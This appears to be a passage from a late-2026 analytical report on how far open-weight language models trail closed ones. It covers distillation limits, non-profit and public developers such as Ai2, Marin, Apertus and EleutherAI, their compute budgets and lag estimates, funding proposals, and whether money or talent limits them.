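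The new defences should provide a test of how much open models depend on closed ones during 2027, as developers finish models trained under them. But the American rule on renting chips followed Anthropic's announcement by less than six weeks, so if open models slow down, it will be hard to tell which restriction caused it. Slower progress in skills that need a good teacher model, but not in those that developers can train with automatic checks, would point to the limits on distillation.

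### When there is no teacher to copy

A lab can make the models it sells harder to distil with better defences, or it can prevent direct distillation entirely by keeping a model internal. Outsiders may still learn from an internal model indirectly, because leading labs use these models to produce training data for the ones they sell. Lambert doubts that any leading lab will stop selling API access to its models, since too many customers depend on it.

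Methods also spread without access to a model. DeepSeek published a way to reduce the memory a model needs (MLA) and a form of reinforcement learning that takes less compute (GRPO), and anyone could adopt them. Researchers who change jobs bring knowledge of failed experiments, which papers seldom include. But Epoch AI doubts that publication or job changes favour followers much, and notes that most Chinese researchers who go to American institutions stay there.

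Of the ways open developers can catch up, independent discovery is the hardest for closed companies to block. Several developers built reasoning models within months of o1. They had to work out most of the training method themselves, but they could test o1 and see what longer reasoning achieved. If a company only announces that an internal model has proved a theorem, rivals learn that such a model is possible, but they can't examine how it approaches a problem or check whether their own models are getting closer.

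How far open models fall behind therefore depends on how long companies hold their models back. A longer wait before each sale adds to the lag only once. If the labs never sell their best models, open developers can still learn from one another, but not skills that none of their models has. They would have to develop each new skill themselves, and the lag would grow for as long as they did so more slowly than the leaders.

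## Models from non-profit and public institutions

If every company stopped publishing weights tomorrow, people could still use the models they already have, and Kimi K3.1 Pro would remain the best open model until a non-profit, university or government released a better one. Several of these institutions already train language models and publish the data and code as well as the weights, but their models are much weaker than Kimi.

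### The main developers

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) is the best known of these institutions. Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, set it up in Seattle in 2014, and it had about 200 staff in March 2026, according to GeekWire. Ai2 released its largest Olmo model, which has 32 billion weights, in November 2025 with the paper *Olmo 3*. Its biggest grant is $152 million over five years, with $75 million from the US National Science Foundation (NSF) and $77 million from Nvidia (Ai2, 2025). That is about $30 million a year, shared with research teams at four universities.

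The Marin project began at Stanford and went public in May 2025. It now belongs to Open Athena, a non-profit, and grew from one full-time employee to ten in its first year there, according to Hall's *Marin 535B-A23B launch note* (2026). In August 2026 it started training a model with 535 billion weights, of which 23 billion are in use at a time. The run was to take about three months on 11 Nvidia racks with 792 chips in total, according to 虎嗅网's *斯坦福大学启动Marin项目，训练5350亿参数大模型并全程公开训练过程* (2026). A foundation set up by Nvidia's Jensen Huang and his wife, Lori, provided the computing. Open Athena's *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (2026) set 1 December as the end date for pretraining.

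Switzerland's Apertus depends least on companies. Two federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, trained it with the national supercomputing centre on Alps, a public supercomputer. The initiative behind it started with more than 10 million processor-hours on Alps and about 20 million francs. The first version, from September 2025, has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in more than a thousand languages. Version 1.5 added 2 trillion tokens, according to Interconnects. The developers publish the weights, the training code and what others need to rebuild the training data.

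EleutherAI became a non-profit in 2023 with donations from companies such as Hugging Face and Stability AI. It trained a model with 20 billion weights in 2022, but has since worked mostly on data and research tools. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) still lists Pythia, a set of research models from 2023 with up to 12 billion weights, as EleutherAI's entry among fully open models. In 2025 EleutherAI and its partners released the Common Pile, eight terabytes of text that is out of copyright or openly licensed, and two models trained on it with 7 billion weights each.

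In an interview with Turing Post, Lambert also mentioned LLM360, which has ties to a university in the United Arab Emirates. The European Union supports OpenEuroLLM, in which about 20 organisations share €37 million over three years. The US Energy Department has started producing open-weight models for science, according to the newsletter The Signal (2026).

### How much computation they use

Pretraining a language model takes roughly six arithmetic operations per token for each weight in use. For Marin's large model, that gives 6 × 23 billion weights × 18.75 trillion tokens, or 2.6 × 10²⁴ operations, close to the 2.7 × 10²⁴ that 虎嗅网 reports. The table compares the largest non-profit and public models with two company-made open-weight models and a closed one. The last two columns show how many times as much computation Amazon's Ergo and xAI's Grok 4 took as each model listed.

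| Model | Weights in use | Training tokens | Operations | Ergo | Grok 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 32 billion | about 6 trillion | 1.2 × 10²⁴ | 9 times | 430 times |
| Marin 535B | 23 billion | 18.75 trillion | 2.7 × 10²⁴ | 4 times | 190 times |
| Apertus 1.5 | 70 billion | 17 trillion | 7.1 × 10²⁴ | 1.4 times | 70 times |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 14.8 trillion | 4 × 10²⁴ | 2.5 times | 125 times |
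| Ergo | 55 billion | 30 trillion (assumed) | 1 × 10²⁵ | – | 50 times |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 5 × 10²⁶ | – | – |

The figure for Ergo is only as accurate as the assumed number of tokens. Epoch AI estimated the figure for Grok 4, a closed model from July 2025, and the figures for the best closed models of late 2026 are probably higher.

Non-profit and public developers use amounts of computation fairly close to those of the companies that publish weights, but very far below those of the closed labs. Apertus took more computation than DeepSeek's R1 but has never come near it in mathematics or programming, and more computation alone would not have closed that gap. DeepSeek used a design in which only a small part of a very large model works on each token, and it followed pretraining with a great deal of reinforcement learning. Apertus's Swiss developers chose a simpler design, gave much of the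 training to languages other than English, and left out websites whose owners had opted out.

### How far fully open models trail

The most recent measurement comes from Marin, which released Snowball on 29 October 2026. Snowball has 67 billion weights but uses only 2 billion at a time. *Post-Training in the Open* (Feuer, 2026) reports that, under the project's own testing rules, Snowball performs as well as OpenAI's gpt-oss and is nine to fifteen months behind the best open-weight models of similar size. The fifteen-month estimate is consistent with the age of gpt-oss, which was almost 15 months old when Snowball was released.

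The lag behind closed models is longer. OpenAI said that the larger gpt-oss model nearly matched o4-mini, from April 2025, and that the smaller one was similar to o3-mini, from January 2025. If Snowball is as good as either gpt-oss model, it trails closed models by about 18 to 21 months. This estimate is rough because it combines two developers' comparisons of their own models. Snowball took about a tenth of the computation of Marin's 32-billion-weight model from 2025, yet its base version beat that model on the tests Marin had reported at the older model's launch. The 535-billion-weight model is taking more than 20 times as much computation as Snowball, so it should come closer to the frontier.

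The lag may be growing. At release, Olmo 3 nearly matched Alibaba's Qwen3-32B, a seven-month-old model of the same size. Snowball's lag of nine to fifteen months comes from a different developer and different tests, so the comparison is weak on its own. But Lambert, who worked on Olmo 3, wrote around the start of June that fully open recipes for post-training were about as far behind as they had ever been and "falling further behind".

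Feuer explains that post-training is the hard part because free software for reinforcement learning is less mature than what the leading labs use, and there is very little good public data for it. Start-ups get around this by buying private datasets from brokers and hiring large engineering teams, but Marin has promised to publish everything, so it cannot use data that it would have to keep secret.

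These figures give a rough idea of what would happen if companies stopped releasing models. Kimi K3.1 Pro matches a closed model from September 2026. If fully open models stayed 18 to 21 months behind, they would reach Kimi's level between March and June 2028. Until then Kimi would remain the best open model, and its lag behind closed models would grow from three months to between 18 and 21 months. After that, the lag of the best open models would stop growing, as long as the non-profits kept up their pace.

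Non-profit and public institutions might do better by training Kimi's weights further instead of starting from scratch, as Cognition did to improve an earlier Kimi model. They might also do worse if companies stop releasing open models, because the institutions now use those models to train their own. Ai2, for example, trains Olmo partly on the outputs of other developers' models, and those models would become outdated.

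### Ai2 in 2026

Ai2 has the strongest record of the non-profits, but in 2026 it lost much of the team responsible. Its chief executive, Ali Farhadi, and chief operating officer, Sophie Lebrecht, left in March. The board's chair, Bill Hilf, told GeekWire that Farhadi wanted to do research at the largest scale, where companies spend billions of dollars a year on computing. Hilf said it was "really hard to do extreme-scale model work inside of a nonprofit" and that the board had to consider whether keeping pace was the best use of donations.

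GeekWire reported that by May at least ten former Ai2 employees had joined Microsoft, where most of them work on the company's own advanced models. They included Hanna Hajishirzi, who had led Olmo, and core team members Luca Soldaini, Kyle Lo and Dirk Groeneveld. Lambert left Ai2 a few weeks later. He wrote in Interconnects' *Farewell Ai2* that he had not got a big post-training project going since Olmo 3 and had come very close to taking a job in industry.

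Ai2's funding had also changed. Allen's company and later his estate used to pay for it, according to The Decoder. Its main supporter is now the Fund for Science and Technology, a foundation that Allen left instructions to create. The foundation considers individual proposals instead of granting an overall annual budget, and people who know the situation told GeekWire that this played a part in the departures. It has $3.1 billion in total, less than the $4.1 billion that Anthropic spent on computing for research and training in 2025.

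Ai2 is still making releases. *Open by design* (Ai2, 2026) reports that the computers NSF and Nvidia are paying for came online near Austin in May, and that Iz Beltagy, a member of the original Olmo team, had returned as a research lead. In October Ai2 released software for training models with trillions of weights, which *Introducing Olmo-core 3* (Wiggers, 2026) describes as one of the main systems behind the next Olmo. As of 3 December, that model had not appeared among Ai2's newest collections on Hugging Face. In a May interview published by Ai2 (2026), the interim chief executive, Peter Clark, emphasised long-term research, robotics, science and the environment, and said little about model size.

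Companies still supply much of what Ai2 needs. Nvidia is paying half of the large grant. In August Hugging Face roughly tripled Ai2's storage, to nearly two petabytes. In November Google gave about $5 million, plus $1.8 million in cloud credits, to turn one of its weather models into an open tool for climate projections (Bishop, 2026, *Ai2 gets $5M from Google*). Marin depends on similar gifts. It trained its earlier models on Google's chips and its largest on computing from the Huangs' foundation. If companies lost interest in open models, the non-profits that would have to replace them might lose support at the same time. The Swiss project is less exposed because it runs on a public computer that the government has already bought.

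### What researchers get besides weights

*How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett and colleagues, 2026) argues that how open a model must be depends on the purpose of the research. A closed model is enough to show that something is possible, or to propose solutions that people can check. Open weights are enough to test a model or compare it with others, because the model stays the same and researchers can run it without the filters and hidden instructions of a commercial product. But weights are only sometimes enough to explain how a model works, and researchers may also need its training data or code. Arnett works at EleutherAI, which has long argued for this kind of openness.

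When a model answers a difficult medical question correctly, it may have worked the answer out, or its training data may have contained the same question. Anyone can search Olmo's training data to check, but nobody outside Moonshot can do this for Kimi. According to Ai2, outside researchers have used Olmo to trace where a model's reasoning skills came from and to find gaps in its medical knowledge.

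Researchers also use *checkpoints*, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, to see when a skill appears or to go back to an earlier point and try different data from there. They have used Pythia's checkpoints for this since 2023, but language models have changed a great deal in that time. On 30 November 2026 Ai2 published a modern replacement, Olmicro, with five models of 275 million to 2.7 billion weights. They are far too weak to compete with Kimi but small enough for a university department to experiment on.

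Some experiments require training a model from scratch and can't be done by studying finished weights. For example, in 2025 EleutherAI and Britain's AI Security Institute removed text about dangerous biology from a training set and trained models with about 7 billion weights on the rest. These models resisted later attempts to teach them the missing knowledge much better than models with ordinary safeguards, and were about as good at everything else. Since further training can undo most safeguards in an open model, filtering the training data is one of the more promising ways to make releases safer.

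A published recipe also lets others check it. *Reproducing Olmo 3 7B Pre-training in MaxText* (Amirkhanyan, Ran and colleagues, 2026) describes how Google engineers rebuilt the smaller Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, from scratch on Google's own chips and used Ai2's logs and checkpoints to confirm that the result matched.

Marin publishes its mistakes as they happen. While it trained its 32-billion-weight model, the error rate kept jumping, and Marin says some outsiders called the run doomed while others thought the jumps looked acceptable. Before starting the 535-billion-weight model, the team trained four small versions using about 1% of the computation of the final run, found a warning sign of instability, and corrected it. Companies do similar exploratory work but usually keep the results private. Ai2 estimates that such exploration takes 82% of the effort of training a model in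 some cases, so sharing the results can save other developers a lot of work.

Most of these benefits would remain even if the models lagged far behind the frontier. The exception is research on abilities that only the strongest models have.

### Proposals for bigger budgets

Marin's three-month run would cost about $7 million if each chip rented for $4 an hour. If final training takes 18% of the computation, as in Ai2's estimate, the whole project would need nearly $40 million of computing, which is more than Ai2's large grant provides in a year for all expenses.

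Several proposals would go well beyond this. In January 2023 a US government task force designed a National AI Research Resource, a shared pool of computers and data for researchers, and estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years. In August 2025 Lambert started the ATOM Project, which calls for American labs with at least 10,000 leading chips devoted to open models. The Centre for Future Generations, a think tank in Brussels, proposed a European "CERN for AI" that would cost €30–35 billion in its first three years. The table compares the yearly cost of these proposals with that of existing projects and with what three companies spent in 2025. The figures for MiniMax and Z.ai cover research computing and staff, scaled up to a full year.

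| | Status | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| OpenEuroLLM | Under way | €12 million |
| Ai2's grant from NSF and Nvidia | Under way | $30 million |
| 10,000 chips for the ATOM Project, at $4 an hour | Proposed | $350 million |
| National AI Research Resource | Proposed | $430 million |
| CERN for AI | Proposed | €10–12 billion |
| MiniMax | Company, 2025 | $250 million |
| Z.ai | Company, 2025 | $510 million |
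| Anthropic, all costs | Company, 2025 | $9.7 billion |

The American proposals are about the size of a Chinese start-up, and only the European one is on the scale of a leading closed lab. The research resource would divide its computers among many projects, so it would help people study models more than build very large ones. A government that paid for a model near the frontier might also decide it was too dangerous or too valuable to publish.

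Lambert later suggested a consortium of companies that would share the cost. Twenty companies paying $15 million a year each could match MiniMax's 2025 budget. But a company that pays nothing can download the same model, so members would need some advantage, such as a say in what the model is good at or a few months' early access.

### Is money the limit, or talent?

In November the podcaster Jordan Schneider asked Dylan Patel why nobody had spent a few billion dollars to build and publish a better model than Kimi. "It's not money, it's talent, man", Patel answered, in an exchange that Lambert quotes. But Patel also says that a shortage of computing power holds back Moonshot, whose researchers he rates as highly as those at the American labs. So even on his account, money decides the outcome between equally skilled teams. Lambert similarly told Turing Post that "resources and talent determine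 outcomes".

The comparison between Apertus and R1 supports Patel's argument, since the Swiss had more computation for Apertus than DeepSeek had for R1 but produced a weaker model. Nvidia's record also supports it, because Nvidia has more money than any non-profit could expect to have, but its models have not come close to the frontier.

Pretraining, however, no longer seems to need many rare experts. In 2023 Stella Biderman thought that most groups could train models of no more than 6 to 10 billion parameters. On most days, a single person kept Marin's 32-billion-parameter run going, according to Google's *Training Marin 32B* (2025). In September 2026 Hall wrote that the 535-billion-parameter run, by a staff of ten, was going "almost boringly well". Better free software and the habit of publishing what went wrong partly explain this.

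Non-profits fall short in post-training, where they lack experienced people, who are scarce, and the best data, which they would have to buy. Lambert said that Ai2 might have to pay millions of dollars for data on the skills that closed labs care about most. It had already spent millions on generating synthetic data for Olmo 3, much of it through a government grant of supercomputer time.

Researchers also tend to go where there is more money. Farhadi left Ai2 to work at a scale it could not afford. Hiring a hundred researchers at $350,000 each, which OpenAI and Anthropic pay junior staff, would cost $35 million a year. That is more than Ai2's whole grant but only about a seventh of MiniMax's budget. Even at that salary, a non-profit couldn't offer shares that might multiply in value. But DeepSeek has hired excellent people for half as much or less, which suggests that researchers also value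 good colleagues, plenty of chips and the freedom to publish.

Non-profits currently seem more limited by money than by talent, because none of them can afford to find out how far its talent would take it. A non-profit with several hundred million dollars a year would run into Patel's problem. Amazon and Nvidia had far more than that to spend, and their best open models of 2026 came out about six and 14 months behind the closed frontier. A lag in that range would be a good result for a well-funded non-profit, and a large improvement on 18 to 21 months.
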